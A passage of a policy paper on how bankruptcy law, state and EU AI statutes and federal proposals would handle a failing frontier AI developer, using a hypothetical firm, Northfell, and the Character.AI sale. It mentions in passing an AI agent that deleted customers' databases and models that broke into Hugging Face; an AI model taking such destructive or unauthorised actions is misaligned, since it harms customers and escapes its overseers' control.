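Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company sell its assets with the court's approval, often "free and clear" of claims against the seller. Buyers pay more because they don't inherit old lawsuits. This protection covers the seller's past acts but not necessarily what the buyer later does with a model, as Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* explains.

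Northfell's buyer would therefore probably not be liable for the customers' $400 million of claims, but it would have to obey any law that applies to it. California's law may not apply, because it defines a frontier developer as a company that trains a frontier model, and the buyer would only have bought one. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 closed this gap by treating anyone who acquired all the rights to a model as its developer.

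The Character.AI bankruptcy shows that a voluntary safeguard may not survive a sale. In 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. A coalition of states told the court that this limit was "voluntary and could be rolled back at any time, including by a purchaser" (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The states wanted any buyer to check users' ages, provide safeguards for people in crisis, and remove characters that pose as doctors or therapists. They also objected to the sale of chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*, 2026).

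The company announced the results of its auction on 2 December, seven weeks after filing. Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by the venture fund Octave, would buy the platform and its models for $24.7 million in cash plus other consideration, and Disney would pay $20 million for its licence, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. The sale now excludes the accounts and data of users under 18. On safety, the company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), says only that the buyer is "committed" to maintaining its standards. The terms could still change, since the states and a court-appointed privacy ombudsman have asked to postpone the approval hearing by a week, according to Geoghegan's *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (2026).

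Chatbot safety laws in California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Qazinform's *Character.AI data sale faces growing opposition from U.S. states*. Character.AI expects to complete its data sale at about the same time. Those laws should apply to the new owner whatever it has promised the court.

In the 2025 sale of 23andMe, a DNA-testing company with about 15 million customers, the buyer made firmer promises. A nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, bought the company for $305 million. It agreed to keep the existing privacy policy, let customers delete their data, and require any later recipient of the data to accept the same policies. The court approved the sale in June 2025, although more than two dozen states had sued to stop it. By then about 1.9 million customers had asked 23andMe to delete their data. People at risk from Northfell's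 model could not protect themselves with a similar request.

Both courts appointed a privacy ombudsman, who advises the judge but can't veto a sale. Congress created the role for sales of personal data that may conflict with a company's privacy policy. Weights are not personal data in the ordinary sense, so Northfell's judge would have no equivalent adviser on whether a buyer could keep a dangerous model secure.

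Northfell could also sell copies of its weights to several buyers. One buyer might pay $600 million for exclusive ownership, while ten might pay $100 million each for a copy. Selling ten copies would bring creditors $400 million more, but ten companies would have to guard the model. Managers who sell assets in bankruptcy must generally seek the best price, so they would need a good reason to choose the single buyer. Exame's *Character.AI vai a leilão com oferta de US$ 10 milhões* (2026) reports that Disney is buying a non-exclusive licence from Character.AI, although the licence excludes finished models.

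### Contracts that end and licences that continue

Section 365 covers contracts under which both sides still have obligations. Northfell can keep such a contract, transfer it to a buyer or reject it. It would reject its computing contract. The supplier might then claim $3 billion for its losses, even after finding other customers for the machines.

A safety term in a contract survives insolvency only if the contract does. A buyer that wants the hospital group's business must take on the whole contract, including the hospitals' right to a security audit. If Northfell rejects the contract, the hospitals can claim damages but cannot require the audit.

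Northfell might also lose software it needs for safety if its monitor runs on a program licensed from another firm. Some courts have held that a bankrupt company can't transfer a non-exclusive licence of this kind without the owner's consent. Morgan Lewis explains that in the federal circuits that include Delaware and California, the company may not even be able to keep the licence for its own use. The owner could demand a higher price or withdraw the program during the bankruptcy case.

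A customer that has licensed a copy of Northfell's weights is in a stronger position. If the weights are a trade secret, the customer can probably keep using them after Northfell rejects the contract, according to the law firm Baker Donelson. But Northfell would no longer have to supply updates, so the copy could stay in use for years while its safeguards went out of date.

### Who gets paid

Suppose the estate raises $8.6 billion, including $600 million from an exclusive sale of the weights. It would pay its creditors roughly in this order.

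| Claim | Owed | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Bank, from the assets pledged to it | $4.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Costs of the case, including lawyers, staff and security since filing | $600 million | $600 million |
| Recent wages up to a limit, and certain taxes | $100 million | $100 million |
| Bondholders | $7.0 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Computing supplier | $3.0 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Customers whose databases the agent deleted | $400 million | $150 million |
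| Shareholders | What is left | Nothing |

The last three groups of creditors have equal rank and receive 37.5 cents on the dollar.

Guarding the weights until they are sold counts as a cost of the bankruptcy case because it protects property that creditors want to sell. The law is less clear about duties that outlast the company. Northfell's trust fund for those duties is $30 million short, and it would receive about $11 million if a court treated the shortfall as an ordinary debt. A broken safety promise that injured nobody in particular would probably create no claim.

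### What the pollution cases would add

Courts have dealt with similar questions about polluted land. In *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), the state had ordered the operator of a hazardous waste site to clean it up. He didn't, a receiver took over the site, and he filed for personal bankruptcy. The US Supreme Court held that his duty had become a debt that bankruptcy could cancel, because the state now wanted only money from him. The Court added that anyone in possession of such a site must still obey environmental law.

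By this reasoning, an order to guard weights that Northfell still holds would not be a debt. But if a government agency had moved the weights to its own servers before the bankruptcy and billed Northfell for storing them, the bill would probably be a debt, and the agency would then wait for payment alongside the bondholders.

*Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986) is closer to the problem of unguarded weights. A bankrupt waste-oil company had more than 70,000 gallons of contaminated oil in leaking containers at a site in New York. Bankruptcy law lets a trustee abandon property that burdens the estate. The trustee abandoned the site, removed its guards and shut down its fire-suppression system. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified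 hazards.

A regulator could use this ruling to stop a trustee from leaving Northfell's weights on an unguarded server, but only if a law required someone to guard them. The Court also limited the rule to laws aimed at imminent and identifiable harm. Creditors could argue that nobody knows whether anyone will steal the model or what a thief would do with it. The regulator would have a much better answer if Northfell's own published tests showed that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Even then, the ruling would not provide money for guards if the estate had none.

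The Supreme Court of Canada went further in *Redwater* (2019). Redwater Energy, a bankrupt Alberta oil company, had licences for 84 wells. Its receiver wanted to sell 17 productive wells and give up most of the rest without plugging them. The court held, five to two, that plugging the wells was a duty to the public and not a debt to the regulator. The estate therefore had to pay for the plugging before the company's main lender received anything.

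If an American court treated the guarding of weights the same way, Northfell's estate would have to add the missing $30 million to the trust before paying the bank. The bank would still be paid in full, and other creditors would receive 37.2 cents on the dollar instead of 37.5. Because creditors would lose so little, the case for priority is stronger than it was for oil wells, which can cost more to close than they are worth. But an American court would be unlikely to follow *Redwater* without new legislation. Alberta's regulator could also block the transfer of a well's licence to a buyer, and no American agency has a similar general power over model weights.

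The American pollution cases, *Kovacs* and *Midlantic*, also don't determine who may buy a dangerous asset. A trustee abandons polluted land because nobody wants to buy it, but Northfell's creditors are much more likely to sell its weights than abandon them.

### Buyers the government might refuse

Export controls could exclude some bidders. An order like the one Anthropic received in June could stop a foreign bidder from buying Northfell's model and complicate a sale to an American company with foreign engineers.

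The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies, can also review foreign purchases of American businesses, including purchases out of bankruptcy, and the president can block them. A full review can take about 105 days. If the value of Northfell's weights halved every nine months, it would fall by nearly a quarter during such a review. Creditors might reasonably prefer a lower American bid that could close at once.

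Splitting a company sometimes satisfies the reviewers. After the battery maker A123 Systems went bankrupt in 2012, the Chinese company Wanxiang bought most of it for about $257 million, and an American company bought the defence business for $2.25 million. Northfell could not easily split its model, because the same weights give the model its skill at both ordinary programming and cyberattacks.

Reviewers also need to know who the buyer is. Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder for the platform one day after that bidder was formed. *Character.AI's Ch. 11 Bidder OK'd After Identity Revealed* (Russ, 2026) reported that the bidder's financial backer was undisclosed until a court filing shortly before the auction. The states also complained that the contract allowed foreign investors whose names only Character.AI would learn, according to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans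 to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*.

A rule that covered only transfers of the weights could leave another gap. Wu (2026) points out in *Bankruptcy as a National Security Risk*, a study of indebted defence contractors, that federal law restricts the transfer of government contracts but does not prevent the resale of the company that holds them. An American investor might similarly buy Northfell's shares and gain control of the weights without transferring them.

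If no permitted buyer appeared, the government or an American rival might take the weights. If neither did, the case would probably move to Chapter 7. A trustee could then keep paying to store the weights, ask the court for permission to destroy them, or try to abandon them, which would normally return them to a company with no staff. A promise like Anthropic's, to preserve weights for the lifetime of the company, would not determine which of these happened.

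Congress has written a rule for disposing of patients' medical records in bankruptcy. A trustee who can't afford to store them must give notice, wait a year for patients or insurers to claim them, and offer any that remain to federal agencies. If nobody takes the records, the trustee must destroy them. A similar rule for model weights would need a much shorter wait and an independent witness to the destruction, and it still could not reach copies held by licensees or thieves.

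### Remedies to arrange before a failure

Britain appoints special administrators for some businesses that provide essential services. When the energy supplier Bulb failed in November 2021, it had about 1.5 million customers. Its administrators had to keep supplying energy, and the government initially set aside £1.69 billion to help. A special administrator for Northfell could be required to secure the weights first, then keep the monitors running while customers moved elsewhere, and then raise money for creditors. American law already requires courts and trustees to consider the public interest when a railroad goes bankrupt. Congress would have to write a similar rule for AI developers, and the government would need to find administrators who understood the technology.

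A trust fund could pay for some of this work if Northfell gave up control of the money early enough. Courts can undo some transfers that an insolvent company makes without receiving fair value, going back two years under federal law and about four under many state laws.

The trust could also own the weights and license them to Northfell. If courts treated this licence like other non-exclusive ones, Northfell could not pass it to a buyer without the trust's consent. The trustees could then refuse a buyer that lacked adequate security. Lenders would dislike this because they could no longer claim the weights, but few lend mainly against weights.

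Contracts can place conditions on a buyer, though Northfell might reject those contracts in bankruptcy. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that contracts bind a laboratory least when they are most needed, because the laboratory can withdraw, restructure or move its work abroad. It concludes that lasting oversight of the most powerful systems will need statutes. A statute could impose security and reporting duties on whoever holds the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model, and require approval for every transfer.

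| Remedy | What a disclosure rule could reveal | What would need new law |
|---|---|---|
| Special administrator | The location of every authorised copy, the staff needed and the monthly cost of safe operation | The administrator's powers and the priority of safety over creditors |
| Money or weights outside the estate | The balance, who controls the trust and when Northfell made each transfer | A requirement to create the trust; Northfell could create one voluntarily now |
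| Conditions on any buyer | Lenders' claims on the weights, licences to use them, and promises that would lapse in a sale | Duties that bind every holder, and a power to refuse a transfer |

Disclosure would help a bankruptcy court even without these new laws, because the judge may have only weeks to assess a sale. According to the states, Character.AI gave bidders information about its safety failures that it had not given the court. If Northfell had published a list of its unfinished safety work before it failed, the judge and regulators would have it on the first day of the case. But a state could not use a disclosure law to put this work ahead of the company's debts, because Congress sets the order of payment in bankruptcy.

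## Which law could require the report, and from whom

No law requires Northfell to list its unfinished safety work, and a bankruptcy judge could read such a list only if the company had written one. Three American states and the European Union require frontier developers to report on safety, but none requires them to disclose whether they can pay their debts, what insurance they have, or how they would shut down.

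### What AI laws require now

California's SB 53 came first. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, it covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those that had more than $500 million in revenue, together with their affiliates, in the previous calendar year. A large developer must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a new model. About every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk assessments for models it uses internally.

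New York and Illinois adopted the same two thresholds and much of the same wording. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed on 6 July and became the first state to require outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The EU's AI Act sets a lower computing threshold. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises the Act and its code of practice, which developers can sign to show how they will comply.

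| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline for serious incidents | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations, with fuller duties above $500 million of revenue | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
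| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, with most duties from January 2028 | The same | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU, AI Act | Developers above 10^25 operations whose models are available in the EU, unless exempt | European AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, or €15 million if that is more |

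The state fines are trivial for the largest developers. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. With a year of revenue at that pace, the largest European fine would be about $2 billion.

The laws also differ on stolen weights. New York and Illinois share California's rule, which covers a theft only if it leads to death or injury. A company that has signed the EU code must report a serious security breach, including a theft of weights, within five days, even if no one is hurt. Northfell might have to report a stolen copy to the EU but not to California. The European system has already had a serious case. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI told the AI Office about its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July, and contrasts this with doubts about whether American state laws could handle similar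 events.

None of the three state laws treats a developer's financial collapse as a safety incident. They define catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, by doing certain things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They exclude a fall in the value of shares from property damage. If Anthropic failed and its shareholders lost $2 trillion, the company would have nothing to report under these definitions unless a model had also done harm.

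New York and Illinois come closest to requiring financial disclosure, because they will make large developers file a statement of who owns them. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a private company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the past five years. A listed company must name only an owner of 50% or more, so Anthropic would probably name nobody. A regulator could learn from the statement who might rescue a private developer, but not whether they would. The final act also drops the June 2025 wording that treated the buyer of a model as its developer, so it has the same gap as California's law.

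The EU code requires signatories to give their risk-management teams appropriate resources, including money. A regulator could use this duty against a developer that cut its safety staff to save cash. But the duty does not require developers to show in advance that they can pay their safety staff next year.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require a yearly compliance audit from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this the most significant difference from the other two states' laws. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out its framework. An auditor could report that Northfell's head of preparedness, Helen Brandt, has no authority to stop a training run, but would have no reason to ask whether the company can repay its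 loan in March.

A developer could bring its finances under these laws voluntarily, because all three states can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. Northfell could promise in its framework to start no new training when its cash falls below the cost of closing. Breaking that promise would probably be a violation. But the fine in California would be at most $1 million, and Northfell could delete the promise if it published the change and a reason within 30 days.

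### What the proposals would add

Several proposals for federal law go much further on testing than the states do. None is known to require a solvency report.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes duties for developers that train models above 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a company that has raised and spent billions but sold little. SB 53's fuller duties do not apply to such a company, although it is more likely than most to run out of money.

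Under Anthropic's plan, developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and have an independent evaluator review it. Fines would rise with worldwide revenue, and a government agency might be able to stop a developer from releasing more models until it corrected a violation. Developers would have to report a theft of weights even if nobody was hurt. The plan would not require accounts, insurance or a wind-down plan from developers. However, they would have to test their defences against intruders and tell the agency what kinds of weakness they had found and how far they had got in fixing them. This would give the agency a register of deferred safety obligations, but only for security.

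OpenAI published a blueprint on 2 June 2026, which Khan (2026) reviews provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Under the blueprint, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate each frontier model before release, but could not block it, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. Developers would also pay for yearly audits and would have no blanket protection from liability for severe harm. Khan considers that liability the part that would give the other duties consequences, but notes that OpenAI states it only as a single principle. Liability deters a developer only up to what it can pay, so the plan relies heavily on solvency but apparently does not require developers to report it.

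Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has proposed the plan that looks most like financial regulation. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, released in August 2026, would have developers send the government confidential quarterly reports and report any material change within four business days. ARI adapted both deadlines from the SEC's rules for listed companies. Government examiners would monitor each developer continuously, as the Federal Reserve's permanent teams monitor the largest banks. Each developer would have to state in its safety framework when it would stop development or deployment, and should halt while anyone with authority disputes whether a safeguard is adequate.

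Yet ARI's quarterly reports would contain no financial figures. They would cover how far AI has taken over the developer's research, including how much computing goes to autonomous work and how much of its output people check. Congress could easily add a page about cash and debts, since the deadlines, confidentiality rules and examiners would already exist.

Google has also published a blueprint, which is not known to include a financial duty. Amodei's November plan concerns the pace of development. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan have released a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act, and other bills are under discussion in Congress. None of these is known to require developers to report whether they can pay.

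The gap is understandable, because these plans mostly aim to stop a working company from releasing a dangerous model, and investors have recently given the leading developers more cash than they could quickly spend. Developers also wrote three of the plans, and few companies volunteer to disclose when they might run out of money.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

SB 53's first test is how much computing went into a model. That test suits a report about one model's dangers, but a report on debts has to cover a company. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should single out companies even when its purpose is safety. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so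 in the current one.

One of their reasons is that training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at programming but almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. Compute is also hard to count. For example, legislators have to decide whether to include failed runs, or the compute one model uses to write training data for another.

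Another reason is that some dangers do not come from any particular model. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm badly, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier developer is more like a bank than a drugmaker, because a widely used model needs constant monitoring. Regulators approve drugs one at a time, since what a drugmaker does after a drug leaves the factory seldom makes it more dangerous, but they supervise the bank itself because bad management can make a safe account risky overnight.

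Ball and Ramakrishnan's comparison supports solvency reports, although they do not propose such reports and leave open what companies should have to do. Monitoring costs money every day, and a safe model can become dangerous if its developer stops paying for monitoring, even if the model's weights stay the same.

One objection is that a company could split itself up to avoid the threshold. Suppose Northfell spent $1.6 billion on research through two subsidiaries, spending $800 million through each. Neither would reach the $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply convincingly that banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that such a split would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. They admit that they have no very good answer to the problem of dangerous abilities spreading to companies far below the threshold.

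A solvency law with a spending or revenue threshold could also stop covering a developer in financial trouble, because such a developer loses revenue and cuts research. If Northfell spent only $700 million this year and planned no increase, the $1 billion test would no longer cover it next year, even though it still held dangerous weights. SB 53's fuller duties would also lapse after a year with revenue of $500 million or less. A solvency law should therefore keep covering a developer until a regulator confirms that it has destroyed its weights or that another company has taken over the weights and the duty to guard them.

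### An SEC rule, an AI statute or a supervisor

The SEC could add the report to what companies already file. A state or Congress could require it in an AI safety law and enforce the requirement with fines. Congress could also create a supervisor for frontier developers and give it powers like those of a bank regulator.

| | SEC rule | AI statute | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private developers | Not covered until they register with the SEC | Covered | Covered |
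| Subsidiaries of large groups | Usually hidden in the parent's accounts | Covered directly | Covered, along with the parent |
| Foreign developers | Only if they register in the United States | Covered if their models are available locally, but hard to punish | Could have to keep money in the country |
| Confidentiality | Reports are almost always public | Already possible for some reports | Normal |
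| Power to act | Penalties for missing or false reports | Fines; the EU can also have a model withdrawn | Orders to raise cash, limit activity or accept new management |

An SEC rule would work best for Anthropic, which would only have to add some lines to reports it already files. The rule would not cover OpenAI until it registers, or MiniMax, which is listed in Hong Kong. The SEC would also have to show that investors need the information, which is hard when the developer is a small unit of a large group, as Google DeepMind is. The SEC could also abandon the rule before any company has followed it, as it did with its climate rule.

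The SEC normally cannot require a company to hold more cash. It can require brokers to keep a minimum amount of capital and to notify the agency the same day if they fall below it. Congress gave the SEC that power because brokers hold other people's money, and would have to pass a similar law to cover companies that hold dangerous model weights.

An AI statute can reach a private company or a subsidiary much more easily. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue, so Alphabet's and SpaceX's sales put their AI units over the revenue threshold however little those units earn. Foreign developers are harder to reach. RAISE applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated in New York, but if a foreign company only publishes its model's weights, New Yorkers can run the model without dealing with the company.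 The company may also have no assets in the state for a court to seize.

New York may be able to require part of the report without a new statute. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the amended act gives the Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules. The act also lets its new AI office "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has staff who can judge whether a company is able to pay its debts.

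The office could argue that a promise to guard weights means little unless the developer can afford to keep it. A developer would reply that the act is about catastrophic risk, and that the examples legislators gave, such as information after an incident, do not concern solvency. A court might well allow a rule requiring developers to report the cost of guarding weights after closure and the money set aside for it, but reject one requiring a full balance sheet.

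Congress could also take this power away. OpenAI's blueprint would replace state laws that address "the same frontier safety risks". Khan expects that phrase to cause years of litigation unless Congress defines it precisely. Anthropic's plan would displace state law only where a strong federal law had taken over a specific function, and ARI's plan would let states go beyond the federal minimum. A New York solvency rule would have a better chance of surviving under either of these two plans than under OpenAI's.

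A supervisor could do more than collect reports. Under a 1991 law, American bank regulators must restrict a bank as its capital falls, and must generally put it into receivership within 90 days once its tangible equity drops to 2% of its assets. A supervisor for AI developers would also need a cash test, because Northfell can't repay its loan even though its equity is 39% of its assets.

Banking law also offers a model for developers owned by larger companies. Since 2010, a company that owns an American bank has had to serve as a source of financial strength for it. A similar duty could make Alphabet pay for Google DeepMind's safety obligations, which would protect the public better than any disclosure about Alphabet's wealth. Foreign banks with at least $50 billion of assets in American subsidiaries must generally hold those subsidiaries through an American company with its own capital.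 Congress could require the same of foreign developers with large American sales.

However, Congress would have to create the supervisor. Having one might encourage lenders to expect a rescue, and the supervisor might fail to act on what it knew, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank. Because there are only about five leading developers, the supervisor would get much of its information from the companies it supervised. Khan warns that an agency that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from whoever has the most technical skill.

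### A one-page report for Northfell

The specimen below describes Northfell on 31 December, three months before its loan is due. In this example, Northfell is a listed company that operates in New York and has more than $500 million of revenue. "If material" means that the SEC could require the line only when it would matter to investors, unless Congress ordered otherwise, as it did for mine safety. "Perhaps now" means that New York's office may be able to require the line under the powers it gains in January. "New law" means that legislators would first have to add a financial duty. The last column shows whether the line should be public if Congress had created a supervisor.

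| Line | Northfell's entry | SEC rule | AI statute | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for the next six months | $2 billion available, $4 billion due in March; $2 billion short | Yes | New law | Yes, public |
| Assets minus debts, with weights at zero | $7 billion if it keeps operating; −$3 billion in a forced sale | Yes | New law | Yes, public |
| Value of the weights to a buyer | $0.6 billion, if the margin halves every nine months | If material | New law | Yes, public |
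| Computing contract | $20 billion over five years, $4 billion of it next year | Yes | New law | Yes, public |
| Accident insurance | $1.6 billion of the $2 billion required | If material | New law | Yes, public |
| Agent monitoring | Tested for the chatbot only; $26 million to $60 million to complete; due 30 June; Helen Brandt | If material | Perhaps now | Yes, public |
| Cyberattack tests | Half unfinished for a model already on sale | If material | Perhaps now | Yes, public |
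| Guarding the weights after closure | Costs $90 million; $60 million in trust | If material | Perhaps now | Yes, public |
| Copies of the weights | Three, with their locations; no lender has a claim on them | No | Perhaps now | Yes, confidential |
| Cash trigger for closing | Crossed; the board has 30 days to find new funding | If material | New law | Yes, confidential |
| Trigger for halting a dangerous model | Not crossed; a six-month halt would cost $1 billion, which Northfell has not set aside | If material | Perhaps now | Yes, public |
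| Last shutdown drill | None; the first is due in May | No | Perhaps now | Yes, public |

Keeping the cash trigger confidential would hide the board's deadline from the bank, but the bank would still see the $2 billion shortage. If Northfell were private, the SEC could not require any of these lines. New York might obtain six of them, including the unfinished tests and the $30 million missing from the trust, but it would not learn from the report that Northfell could run out of money in March.
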